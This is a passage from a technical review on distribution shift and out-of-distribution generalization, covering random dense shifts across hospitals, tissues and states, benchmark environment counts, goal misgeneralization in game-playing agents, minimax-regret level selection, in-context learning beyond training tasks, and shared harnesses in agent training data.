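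The number of experiments is small only if each one can randomize many variables at once. For 1,000 variables, the paper's formula gives about 265 experiments if each can randomize at most ten variables, and 999 if each can randomize only one. The results also assume that no hidden variable affects two of the measured ones. *Almost Optimal Intervention Sets for Causal Discovery* (2012) adds that fewer experiments may be enough if observational data have already ruled out many of the possible causal graphs.

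A designer who only wants a good predictor needn't learn the whole causal graph. In *Active Invariant Causal Prediction*, Gamella and Heinze-Deml (2020) use earlier results to choose each experiment, aiming to find the direct causes of one target quickly. They stress that the benefit of an experiment depends heavily on which variables it changes and how. An algorithm can also choose the environments, for instance by picking the game levels on which an agent does worst.

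In a hospital, a designer could scan the same patients on two machines or cover the metal token before taking the image. But this works only for features the designer has thought of and can control. For example, someone had to notice the inverted colours at Mount Sinai before anyone could design an experiment around them.

### Is nature an adversary?

In their paper on the online game, Rosenfeld and colleagues object that real shifts are rarely adversarial. If the same test distribution keeps appearing, they argue, it is more likely to be typical of the future than chosen to cause the largest possible loss. A learner that always prepares for the worst case gives up accuracy unnecessarily. They also criticize benchmarks that use one unusually hard test environment, and cite a comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in which no method beat ERM on average over several choices of test environment.

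This objection is strong for test environments that nobody chooses. It is weaker for credit scores and insurance, where people gain from changing the prediction, and weaker still for training environments. An adversary can best hide a spurious feature by keeping it the same in every training environment, but this can also happen without intent. For example, a research group may recruit hospitals that already share an archive because this is cheap. Those hospitals may have bought scanners from the same supplier because it offered a discount, and they may all place the same token in the corner of the image because a manual recommends it. Each decision is reasonable, but together they can hide a spurious feature as completely as an adversary would.

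The worst cases therefore deserve different weights. Cost and convenience often leave a feature unchanged across environments, so a learner should take seriously any failure that requires only this repetition. But cost and convenience do not tend to produce exact numerical coincidences, such as the exceptional pairs of environments in an analytic family. The failure of linear IRM on two bits is also a realistic concern, because it requires no such coincidence and occurs over a wide range of environments, as long as the invariant feature is strong and colour agrees with the label in most of the training data.

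Before collecting data, a research group can ask whether the reason the hospitals were easy to recruit could also make some feature of their images the same. If so, adding one hospital that was hard to recruit may reveal more than adding ten that were easy.

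## Do real datasets look like independent draws?

Researchers have begun to measure how environments differ, using data from laboratories, shops, states and human tissues. Most of them take many features, compute the difference in each feature's mean between two environments, and divide it by that feature's standard deviation.

If shifts are random and dense, the differences between environments should spread over all the features like draws from one bell curve. If shifts are confined to a few directions seen in training, a few combinations of features should differ a lot and the rest only by sampling error. If environments are independent, one environment's differences should not predict another's. If invariant features exist, some combinations should not shift at all. The theorems that need only a few environments require dense, independent shifts in the spurious features and no shift in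 the invariant ones, so evidence of randomness alone doesn't show that they apply.

### A model of many small reweightings

*Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (Jeong and Rothenhäusler, 2025) divides the possible outcomes of a target distribution into m cells of equal probability. For example, one cell might contain older patients with severe symptoms who recovered. Each environment k multiplies the probability of cell j by a random positive weight W_j^k and rescales so that the probabilities add to one. The weights are independent from cell to cell, but two environments can have correlated weights in the same cell. Because the cells are defined by both the inputs and the label, the reweighting changes both how common each kind of patient is and how the label depends on their features.

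Let φ be any numerical feature, measured from its mean in the target distribution, and let φ_j be its average in cell j. If the weights have mean 1, the mean of φ in environment k is approximately

(1/m) Σ_j φ_j (W_j^k − 1).

This is a sum of many small independent terms, so it is approximately normal. As the cells become finer, its variance approaches Var(W^k)·Var(φ)/m, and its covariance with the same mean in environment i approaches Cov(W^i, W^k)·Var(φ)/m. Jeong and Rothenhäusler call this the distributional central limit theorem. It assumes that each environment has far more than m examples, which makes sampling error negligible compared with the shift.

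The factor in front of Var(φ) is the same for every feature. With 400 cells and weights of variance 1, the mean of any feature, whether a patient's age or the product of two pixels, moves by about 0.05 of the feature's standard deviation. The relation between features and the label also shifts. In a group that makes up 4% of the population, the average label moves by about 0.25 of the label's standard deviation within that group. A single table of variances and covariances, with 990 distinct entries for 44 environments, describes the shifts of all features, which is a strong claim but easy to test.

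### Three diagnostics

The simplest test uses the statistic

T = (mean in environment k − mean in the target) / (sd · √(1/n_k + 1/n_0)),

where n_k and n_0 are the sample sizes. A QQ plot sorts the values of T for many features and plots them against the values expected from a standard normal distribution. Without any shift, the points lie on a line of slope 1. Random dense shifts give a steeper straight line. If both samples have 5,000 examples and the slope is 3, the mean of a typical feature has moved by about 0.057 standard deviations. When only a few features shift, the middle of the plot keeps a slope of 1 and the ends bend away, which gives an S-curve.

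A straight QQ plot shows that the shifts follow a bell curve across features, but it doesn't show that the environments are independent of each other. If ten hospitals shared the same thousand small changes, they would give ten straight plots but amount to a single draw. Jeong and Rothenhäusler check for this dependence by plotting the feature means in one environment against those in another. If the shifts are correlated, the points fall near a sloping line.

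Jeong and Rothenhäusler's third tool, a distributional regression, approximates the target's feature means by a weighted sum of the means in the other environments, with weights that add to one. Each feature counts as an observation and each environment as an explanatory variable. They prove that the usual t-tests and F-tests remain valid, with degrees of freedom that depend on the number of features and environments, not the number of patients.

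### Forty-four human tissues

The paper's main example uses data from the Genotype-Tissue Expression project (GTEx), which measured gene activity in 44 tissues from 450 donors. Each tissue is an environment. Each feature is the product of the standardized activity levels of two genes, for 1,000 randomly chosen pairs.

The QQ plots against brain cortex looked normal, as the model predicts, but the scatter plots showed that the tissues are not independent. A straight line explained 70.8% of the variation for one pair of tissues and 1.7% for another. Jeong and Rothenhäusler suggest that shared donors and the proximity of some tissues cause such correlations.

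These plots show the values themselves rather than departures from a target, so gene pairs that behave alike in all tissues also push the points towards a line. This effect is probably small. If the shifts were independent apart from a pattern shared by all tissues, every pair of tissues would have at least the correlation that pattern produces, but the weakest reported pair has a correlation of only about 0.13, compared with 0.84 for the strongest.

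The regression for brain cortex used four other tissues:

| Tissue | Weight | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Brain frontal cortex | 0.785 | 42.6 |
| Brain cerebellum | 0.169 | 7.8 |
| Visceral fat | 0.046 | 1.8 |
| Subcutaneous fat | −0.0001 | −0.004 |

The nearest tissue thus receives almost four fifths of the weight. The F-test clearly rejects equal weights, which leave about twice as much variation unexplained as the fitted weights. These four tissues are therefore far from equally useful as environments for predicting brain cortex.

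### California, Puerto Rico and Galton's problem

Jeong and Rothenhäusler also predicted people's incomes from US census data. The training data came first from California and then increasingly from Puerto Rico, and the test data came from other states. They weighted the two sources by comparing the shares of people in about 500 occupations with those in the test state.

For Texas, adding a little Puerto Rican data lowered the error. With more, the error rose again if all examples had equal weight or if each person was weighted by their similarity to Texans, but it stayed low if each source had a single weight. For Washington State, Puerto Rican data raised the error from the start under the first two schemes, while the third gave it a weight near zero. The other test states resembled one of these two. The experiment shows that a second environment can be nearly worthless for a particular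 target, but it does not test whether the shifts are random, because weighting by similarity can also help when they are systematic.

A similar grouping appeared in a test of how a model uses its inputs. For an income task, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) reports that a shift detector reached an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.70 for inland states, but a higher value for Puerto Rico. This pattern of a cluster with one outlier does not look much like independent draws from a single bell curve.

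An environment can also be close to a mixture of its neighbours. Jeong and Rothenhäusler give a hypothetical example in which California's weights are 0.7 times Washington's plus 0.3 times Nevada's, plus noise. Without the noise, California would add nothing to IRM, because its risk would be a weighted average of the risks in the other two states, and any classifier optimal in both would also be optimal in California. General position rules out exact mixtures, but if the noise is small, California still adds little new evidence.

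Anthropologists call this difficulty Galton's problem. In the 1880s, Francis Galton objected to a comparison of marriage customs across societies because related or neighbouring societies may have inherited or copied their customs from one another, and so would not be separate data points. Jeong and Rothenhäusler note that meta-analyses usually treat studies as independent even though this assumption often fails. Their own model reduces to the standard meta-analysis formula, in which each study's result is a common value plus independent error, only if the weights are independent across environments.

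Environments can be correlated without imitating one another. *Nonparametric Regression for Random Unbiased Perturbations* (2025) gives the example of a snowstorm that delays flights to and from Chicago together while leaving most others on time. Environments can also be correlated over time. In the model in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025), the weights in one period can depend on those in the previous three.

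### When every feature shifts

The tissue data support random shifts, but the shifts are dense, which is a problem for the theorems about invariant features. Jeong and Rothenhäusler distinguish dense shifts from sparse ones, which leave part of the distribution unchanged, and warn that under dense shifts there "might be no invariant representation".

In the Gaussian model, subtracting one environment from another cancels the invariant features. Under random reweighting, the covariance difference between two environments generally has full rank in all d_c + d_s dimensions, so the two-environment procedures described earlier would discard every feature. IRM has the same problem with enough environments. If the variances are equal and all the means are in general position, then by the affine-hull test, d_c + d_s + 1 environments leave no informative linear score that satisfies IRM's constraint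 exactly.

A practical method could tolerate small shifts in the invariant features. If the invariant features moved by 0.05 standard deviations and the spurious ones by 1, any cutoff between the two values would separate them. But the random reweighting model has no gap in which to place a cutoff, because every combination of features moves by the same fraction of its own standard deviation.

In a world like this, a learner should average over environments rather than try to exclude features. Jeong and Rothenhäusler prove that the expected excess error of weighted ERM is proportional to βᵀΣβ, where β contains the environments' weights and Σ contains the covariances between environments. With equal weights and equal correlations, the error is inversely proportional to the effective number of environments and has no threshold at d_s + 1 environments.

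That result treats the target as fixed. If a new hospital is itself a random reweighting, their extension to random targets implies an excess error proportional to

(1 − ρ)(1 + 1/K)

for K training hospitals, where ρ is the correlation between any two hospitals, including the new one. Going from one training hospital to infinitely many therefore cuts the excess error only in half. Correlation reduces the error here because the new hospital shares it. For a hospital outside the group, the same correlation would make the training data less informative.

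### Laboratories, survey panels and states

Jeong and Rothenhäusler expect some datasets to combine sparse and dense shifts. Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026) model this combination in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*. In their model, a systematic change first alters the distribution of some features, and then a random reweighting perturbs everything. They tried the model on three collections of sites. In each test, they used the outcomes at one site to predict the average outcome, or the average effect of a treatment, at a second site, where they used only people's background features. They checked how often a 95% prediction interval contained the value measured at the second site.

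The intervals allow for a random shift whose size is estimated from the background features alone. Good coverage therefore suggests that outcomes shift about as much as the features do, as the distributional central limit theorem predicts.

The first collection was the Pipeline project, in which 25 laboratories repeated experiments on ten hypotheses in 29 populations. The organizers had invited sites where they expected the original findings to hold. Methods that corrected only for differences in background features often gave intervals that were too narrow. The method for purely random shifts had reliable coverage, and for one hypothesis its error was up to 40% lower.

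The second collection had 13 survey panels that researchers had chosen because they differed. After Jin and Rothenhäusler corrected for the systematic part, the remaining differences were close to normally distributed in the examples they plotted. Surprisingly, the purely random method predicted almost as well as the hybrid one.

The third collection consisted of US states, and the outcome was the share of people earning more than $50,000. The new methods again beat the older ones, but their intervals were still too narrow for several states, including California, New York and Tennessee. Jin and Rothenhäusler suggest that incomes may shift more than the background features do. If so, one number can't describe the shifts of all features, and the model fails for the outcome, which matters most for prediction.

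In *Beyond Reweighting* (2024), Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler examined 680 replication studies at 65 sites. Differences in background features did not explain away the differences in results. However, after they standardized both shifts, the shift in outcomes that these features left unexplained was often no larger than the shift in the features themselves. An adversary would more likely leave the features alone and change the outcomes, so this pattern fits random shifts better.

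The evidence for randomness is strongest where people tried to make the environments alike. Laboratories in a replication project, unlike states and hospitals, follow a common protocol, which removes many systematic differences before anyone collects data.

A single missing feature can produce a systematic difference. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia without information about education, then tested it in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. The relation between the remaining features and employment differed between the states, and the model did worse in Maryland. This was a constructed example, but education affects many other features, so omitting it would shift them together rather than independently.

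The choice of environments also affects which quantities shift. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) compared census data from all 50 states for 2014 to 2018. States differed mostly in the inputs, while years within a state differed mostly in the label. Researchers could therefore reach different conclusions from the same data depending on whether they treat states or years as environments.

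### Shop sales, blood lead and hospital payments

Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, applied the QQ test to three more datasets. They first combined the features and the outcome into uncorrelated variables with variance 1, so that the same difference would not be counted several times through correlated variables.

Sales of 50 items in ten shops fitted the random model best. The QQ plots were roughly straight and steeper than sampling error would explain. However, all nine comparisons used the same shop as the source, so any two of them would have a correlation of about one half even if the ten shops were independent. The nine plots therefore provide less evidence than nine independent comparisons would.

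In blood lead measurements from a US health survey, the change from 2001 to 2005 was hardly distinguishable from sampling error, but the QQ plots for 1999 to 2015 and 1999 to 2017 were clearly S-shaped. If survey years were independent draws, the typical difference between two years would not depend on how far apart they were. A random walk could explain why distant years differ more, but under the random model it would still give straight QQ plots. The S-curves suggest that some quantities changed far more than others. With only 16 input features, though, each plot has few points, and only a handful determine the shape of its ends.

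Data on hospital payments under Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, fell between these two cases. Random shifts accounted for part of the difference between California and other states, but the plots again departed from a straight line at the ends.

Zhang and Rothenhäusler also used the random model and subgroup averages to adapt a predictor to a new environment. For pairs of survey years at least a decade apart, this lowered the mean squared error for blood lead from 0.107 to 0.074, although the model fitted many of those pairs poorly. In the Medicare data, the error fell by 26–39% in Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin but hardly changed in Missouri and Indiana. Better predictions are therefore weak evidence that the shifts are of the assumed kind.

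### What standard benchmarks contain

Researchers usually test methods for domain generalization on a small set of public benchmarks. Ye, Li and colleagues, in *OoD-Bench* (2022), measured two kinds of shift in them. Diversity shift occurs when one environment contains feature values that never appear in the other, such as a new drawing style. Correlation shift occurs when both environments contain the same values but relate them differently to the label. If p and q are the distributions in training and testing, and z stands for the non-causal features, the definitions are

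diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over values z that occur in only one of the two,

correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over values z that occur in both.

Diversity shift and correlation shift both lie between 0 and 1. In Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled training images and 10% of the test images. With colour as the only non-causal feature, the diversity shift is 0 and the correlation shift is 0.75. For real images, Ye and colleagues trained a network to distinguish training data from test data and estimated both shifts from the features it learned.

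Most datasets had almost exclusively one kind of shift. Diversity shift dominated in PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita, which contain photographs or other pictures, and in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals. Correlation shift dominated in Colored MNIST, NICO and a modified version of CelebA. The correlations in Colored MNIST were set by hand, so its shifts don't show how often such correlations reverse in nature.

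The Gaussian model covers only correlation shift, because under it any feature value can occur in any environment. This limitation may help explain why methods based on the model do poorly on many benchmarks. On Colored MNIST, IRM reached 60.2% accuracy and ERM 29.9%. On the four datasets dominated by diversity shift, IRM averaged 70.3% and ERM 70.5%. By Ye and colleagues' scoring, none of the 15 specialised methods beat ERM overall on both groups of datasets.

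The benchmarks also contain few environments. Wang, Wu and Zhang, in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* (2024), counted them:

| Benchmark | Environments |
|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 3 |
| VLCS, PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita | 4 each |
| Camelyon17 | 5 |
| Rotated MNIST, DomainNet | 6 each |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 16 |
| GlobalWheat (images of wheat) | 47 |
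| RxRx1 (images of cells) | 51 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 80 |
| iWildCam | 323 |
| OGB-MolPCBA (molecules) | 120,084 |

These counts include the test environments. With three training environments, comparing means can reveal at most two spurious directions per class. We can't tell from such data whether the spurious features are in general position or whether their shifts are dense.

Wang, Wu and Zhang argue that the poor results come from having too few environments. They analyze a worst case in which each environment sets each input's label by tossing a biased coin, and the learner must find the more likely side. An environment provides only one toss per input, however many examples it contains. They prove that reducing the excess error to ε can require on the order of 1/ε² environments. The environments in this construction are independent, but the relation between inputs and labels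 varies across them for every input, so the bound doesn't apply to problems with an invariant feature.

They also trained nine methods on versions of Colored MNIST with up to 192 environments. They drew each environment's colour correlation uniformly at random, and the test images had no such correlation. ERM's accuracy rose from 67.0% with four environments to 72.3% with ten and 74.4% with 192, close to the 75% maximum achievable from shape alone. IRM's rose from 55.0% to 72.9% but stayed below ERM's throughout.

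This improvement depends on the environments being equally likely to have a positive or negative correlation. As environments were added, these correlations increasingly cancelled in the pooled data, like those of the two opposite hospitals in the earlier example. The experiment therefore supports collecting more environments only if the new ones are likely to reverse the correlations in the old ones.

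### How to check a collection of environments

The published diagnostics and the theory in earlier sections suggest the following procedure. It requires labelled data from every environment and works best on a moderate number of features, such as the outputs of a trained network's last layer.

1. **Group the environments by origin.** Before looking at any results, record each environment's owner, equipment supplier, region, year and data-processing software. Two hospitals that share most of these belong in one group even if they have different names.

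2. **Compute the singular values of the means.** Rescale the features so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1 within each class. For one class, put each environment's mean in a row of a matrix and subtract the average row. The singular values of this matrix measure how much the environments vary along each of its main directions. To see how large they would be through sampling error alone, shuffle the examples of that class among the environments and repeat the calculation.

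With 20 hospitals, 100 features and 400 patients of that class per hospital, sampling error alone gives singular values of roughly 0.28 to 0.72. Three values far above this range and 16 within it would suggest shifts in three directions. If every feature shifted independently by 0.1 standard deviations, the range would be about 0.63 to 1.61.

3. **Do the same for the covariances.** Subtract the covariance matrices of two environments and examine the size of the eigenvalues. This takes far more data. In the same example, sampling error alone produces eigenvalues of up to about 1.4, more than the variance of any feature. Reducing this to 0.1 would take about 80,000 patients per hospital, so it is better to choose ten or so combinations of features first.

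4. **Test the directions that seem not to shift.** Twenty hospitals can differ in at most 19 directions, so the means appear perfectly stable in the other 81. To find out whether this stability is real, choose the most stable directions using half of the groups and measure their shifts in the other half. Under dense random shifts, they will move about as much as any other direction. If they hardly move, methods that look for invariant features have something to find.

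5. **Look for unusually large shifts.** Jin and Rothenhäusler estimate the size of the random shift by requiring the squared standardized differences to average 1. They then flag the model if the largest of M differences exceeds the normal quantile for 1 − 0.025/M, which is 3.48 for 100 features. Several large shifts can hide one another in this test. If ten of 100 features differ by ten times the usual amount, they inflate the estimated random shift so much that their standardized differences fall to about 3.0, and the test misses all ten. Using the median of the squared differences instead of their average largely avoids this.

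6. **Measure correlation within and between groups.** Correlate the rows of the matrix of means. Subtracting the average row makes independent environments slightly negatively correlated, by about −0.05 for 20 hospitals. Clearly higher correlations within groups mean that the number of groups is a better guide to the amount of evidence than the number of hospitals. A distributional regression can also show whether a few neighbours reproduce an environment almost exactly.

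7. **Hold out whole groups.** Train on all groups but one, test on the one left out, and repeat for each group. Holding out a single hospital can be misleading because its sister hospitals stay in the training data.

The difference in the last step can be large. Suppose there are five chains of ten hospitals, with a correlation of 0.6 within each chain and none between chains. If a learner predicts the mean of a feature at one hospital from the average of the other nine in its chain, the expected squared error is 0.44 times the variance between hospitals. If it uses the average of the 40 hospitals in other chains instead, the error is 1.16 times that variance. Five chains give only five test results, so their average will be imprecise. None of these checks can detect a common component.

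## Do training tasks look like independent draws?

Many training tasks, unlike hospitals and states, are produced with a random number generator. A program that builds game levels takes a random seed, and every seed gives a new level. If each level counts as an environment, the levels are independent draws from one population, and the designer can produce as many as any theorem requires. The guarantee of Dwork and colleagues then applies without the earlier doubts about sampling, as long as the test levels come from the same program.

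However, the seed determines only what the designer chose to randomize. Suppose the program draws the walls and monsters at random but always puts the goal in the same place. The shifts are then independent and dense for the walls and monsters, but zero for the goal's position. That position is a common component, so a million levels provide no more evidence about it than one.

### The coin at the end of the level

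*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the video game CoinRun to test whether agents trained by trial and error cope with new levels. The agent starts at the far left, avoids obstacles, and earns its only reward by collecting a coin at the far right. A random seed determines everything else about each level.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The coin was the invariant feature and the right-hand end was the spurious one, but they coincided in all 100,000 training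 levels, so running to the right earned the same reward as collecting the coin.

Two further tests support this reading. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The part of the network that estimates future reward also produced much higher estimates at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them.

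The share of coins an agent collects is a poor measure of whether it pursues them, because an agent that ignores the coin often reaches it by accident. In a later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for the baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect that the standard agent was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in a growing share of the training levels. Doing so in 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. Out of 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000, which is a lot of evidence about the coin's position, which had previously never varied.

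The coin doesn't have to appear everywhere in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere, as one would hope if any variation in a direction is enough to expose it. The result was less encouraging in a maze game, where Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in the upper right corner and let the cheese appear in a gradually larger region around that corner. The mouse got better at finding cheese elsewhere as the region grew, but it kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

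When two features always appear together in training, the data can't determine which one the agent will follow. In another maze, the reward was always a yellow diagonal line. When tested with a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. The designer could have meant either the colour or the shape, so the agent's preference for colour must have come from the network and the training algorithm.

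### When few levels separate the two goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens as the share of informative training levels shrinks. It compares a true goal, such as reaching the cheese, with a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner. A share α of the training levels is separating, meaning that an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still do badly on the true goal. In the remaining levels, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal.

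Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes the average return over randomly sampled levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training stops at a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If α, the share of levels that separate the goals, is at most ε, that policy may pursue the proxy everywhere. This is because a proxy-seeking policy loses nothing in levels that don't separate the goals and at most 1 in levels that do, so its average loss is at most α. If 1% of levels separate the goals, an agent that ignores the cheese loses at most 0.01 in average return.

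With 100,000 levels and α = 0.1%, the agent sees about 100 separating levels, so this differs from missing a rare environment altogether. The evidence is in the data but has little weight in the average, as with ERM and the one reversed hospital in ten. The theorem shows only that such a failure is possible, since it doesn't model which of the nearly optimal policies a network tends to find.

To see how often it happens, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid-world games and varied α from 0.001% to 10%, along with 0% and 100%:

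- In the first game, the cheese is usually in the corner of the maze, and separating levels put it elsewhere.
- In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and separating levels move it off the dish.
- In the third, the agent needs keys to open chests, and only opening chests earns a reward. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key is useful. Separating levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that keeps collecting keys wastes its time.

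With random sampling, the agents pursued the wrong goal in the corner game and the key game until about 10% of the levels were separating. In the dish game, about 1% was enough, and much longer training helped only slightly there. These thresholds represent a large number of levels, since even 1% of a large training run is a great many mazes. Langosco and colleagues found 2% sufficient in CoinRun but did not test smaller shares, so the four games together suggest a threshold between a fraction of a per cent and 10%, depending on the game.

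### Choosing the levels by regret

The alternative is to let an opponent choose the levels. The regret of a policy in a level is the return of the best policy for that level minus the policy's own return. Minimax regret training looks for the policy with the smallest regret when the opponent picks the distribution of levels that maximizes that regret. Although the opponent is an adversary, it helps training as a designer would, because it picks levels that expose the policy's mistakes instead of hiding them. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in exactly the levels where the cheese is out of the corner, so the opponent keeps choosing those levels until the agent changes its behaviour.

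In their second theorem, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the minimax optimum loses at most ε under every distribution of levels, regardless of α. The proof is also short when the agent can see the whole level, because some policy is then optimal in every level. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero, so a policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level.

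Practical methods only approximate such an opponent, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two of them. Prioritized level replay samples levels at random, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest regret in a buffer for further training. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to the levels in the buffer. Both require the best possible return in a level, which the researchers either computed exactly or estimated from the highest return the agent had achieved there.

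In the corner game, all versions led to the right goal at α = 1%, where random sampling failed, and some also did at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret did so in all three games at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. Level replay with estimated regret was the weakest combination.

The opponent can only amplify separating levels it finds, and it failed in two cases. When these levels are extremely rare, the buffer may not pick up enough of them. At α = 0 there were none to amplify, because the edits in the main experiments couldn't turn an ordinary level into a separating one. When the edits could do this, ACCEL prevented the failure even at α = 0.

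The other failure came from the estimates of regret. In the key game, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than random sampling. Separating levels, which matter most, have few chests, so the agent rarely gets a high return there by luck. The method then underestimates what a better agent could achieve on these levels and treats them as if there were little left to learn.

Minimax regret works well for features that vary too rarely, but not for features the designer forgot to vary, because even a perfect opponent can choose only among levels that the program can represent. If the position of the cheese isn't a parameter, for example, no opponent can move it. The method also needs a reward that remains correct in unusual levels, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume but acknowledge may fail in practice.

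### Prompts from part of a space

In-context learning is a cleaner way to test what a model does outside the region its training tasks came from. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, receives a few worked examples in its input and must answer a new question of the same kind without any change to its weights. Each prompt is a task, and the researcher can draw tasks from a region of any shape.

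*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) trains models on tasks of the form y = w·x + noise, where w is a vector of length one in ten dimensions. Each prompt contains up to 50 examples with the same w. During training, w comes only from a cap of the sphere, the set of vectors within an angle φ of a fixed centre. The cap is half the sphere at φ = 90° and the whole sphere at 180°. The paper then tests the models on vectors at every angle from the centre.

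Up to about 120°, the models did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Above that, they did equally well everywhere, including on tasks nearly opposite to the centre. Label noise moved the transition to about 135°. It stayed near 120° when the researchers cut the number of layers from ten to two or three, and when they changed the dimension of the tasks.

This is less impressive than it may sound in ten dimensions, because a cap of 120° already covers 94% of the sphere and the models had to extend their skill only to the remaining 6%. The result in three dimensions is more impressive, because the cap covers only 75% of the sphere.

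The size of the tasks' common component doesn't explain the transition. In ten dimensions, the average of all training vectors has length 0.76 for a cap of 45°, 0.26 for 90° and 0.04 for 120°. The models fail at 90° in ten dimensions but succeed at 120° in three dimensions, although the average has nearly the same length there (0.25). Goddard and colleagues leave a theory of the transition to future work.

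The models that generalized beyond their training cap had not fully exploited the restriction to that cap, so they had not found the best solution to their training problem. The best predictor for a cap never estimates a vector outside it. Models trained on small caps did exploit the restriction, since they beat ordinary least squares on tasks from the cap when given only a few examples. Like a spurious feature, the restriction helps on tasks from the training distribution.

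The number of distinct tasks also matters. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models with between 4 and 2,048 tasks. Models trained on too few tasks memorised them. Models trained on many tasks generalised only within the cap if it was small, and everywhere if it was large. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds, in a simplified model that allows exact calculation, that the threshold in the number of tasks persists when the training tasks favour some directions over others.

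### Reaching the span but not beyond it

A cap, however small, contains vectors that differ in every direction. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, study tasks that leave some directions out entirely. They analyse a transformer with a single simplified (linear) attention layer. If all training vectors w come from one r-dimensional subspace, and the test vectors come from a subspace tilted away from it by an angle θ, the expected squared error with very long prompts is

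r·sin²θ + σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the label noise. The reason is that the trained model projects each task onto the training subspace and discards the rest. For r = 5, the avoidable part of the error is 1.25 at 30° and 5 at 90°, and longer prompts don't reduce it.

If each training task instead comes from one of two perpendicular subspaces, the model learns to project onto the span of both. It can then handle tasks at any angle between them, even though no training task mixed the two. Similarly, a small GPT-2 model trained on three cosine functions, one per prompt, could also learn their combinations, whereas a model trained on only one of them could not.

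This agrees with the earlier results on seen directions, but models can still fail on tasks within the span of their training tasks. Goddard and colleagues trained models on tasks from narrow caps, which span the whole space, and the models failed on tasks outside the caps. The theorem covers linear attention with long prompts and tasks centred on zero, while a full transformer can also learn that its tasks cluster around one vector.

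Models also seem to learn what their tasks have in common before they learn the differences. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* that when the subspaces overlap, linear attention learns the shared directions first and then the rest quickly. Goddard and colleagues similarly observed that, with a cap of 45°, their transformer performed early in training like one given only the part of the input along the centre of the cap. Learning the shared part first does no harm in these experiments because that part is useful, whereas in CoinRun the shared part was a spurious feature, the right-hand end of the level.

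### What the training tasks of agents have in common

Language-model agents train on tasks such as repairing a program or filling in a spreadsheet. Besides the problem, each task has a harness (the software that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results), a set of tools, and a grader that determines the reward. Thousands of tasks may share the same harness, tools, and grader, and each of these can become a common component.

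Training tasks can share details as small as a folder name. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, describes a collection of office tasks for which the developers varied the folder path, the user name, and the names of the tools and their arguments.

In another part of the same project, a language model reads a source file and proposes ways in which a task based on it could vary, and a separate program picks one at random. In the report's words, the model "defines the support but does not choose the draw". This prevents the model from selecting the same option every time. But the same model proposed the options for about 170,000 tasks, guided each time by the same long description of office work, so any feature it never proposed varying may be the same in all of them.

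Many tasks also share a harness. *Orchard* (2026) used about 107,000 records of agents working on 19,287 programming tasks, and 89% of the records came from one of two harnesses. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that an agent trained on a single harness often learns that harness's conventions along with the task. Such an agent issues more unreadable commands when the command format changes and does worse when the harness presents earlier steps in a different order. The developers therefore trained with several harnesses.

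An agent can perform worse on a new harness even when the harness is better. In *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026), researchers let a web agent make two clicks in one step. The agent had trained with a single interface and learned to act through it, and its success rate fell at first, although the new option made better results possible. After further training, this harness gave the best agent.

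Several projects have measured how varied their tasks are. *AgentMercury* (2026) describes about 43,300 business tasks in 4,326 simulated companies and other settings, with 842 tools. One training run used 3,200 of the tasks, from 2,313 settings. If every setting has ten tasks, picking 3,200 at random would reach about 2,320 settings, so the spread across settings looks like that of independent draws. But every task offers 10, 14, 18, 22 or 26 tools, because the generator adds a varying number of resources to a core set of tools. If an agent came to depend on the core set, no task in the collection would reveal it.

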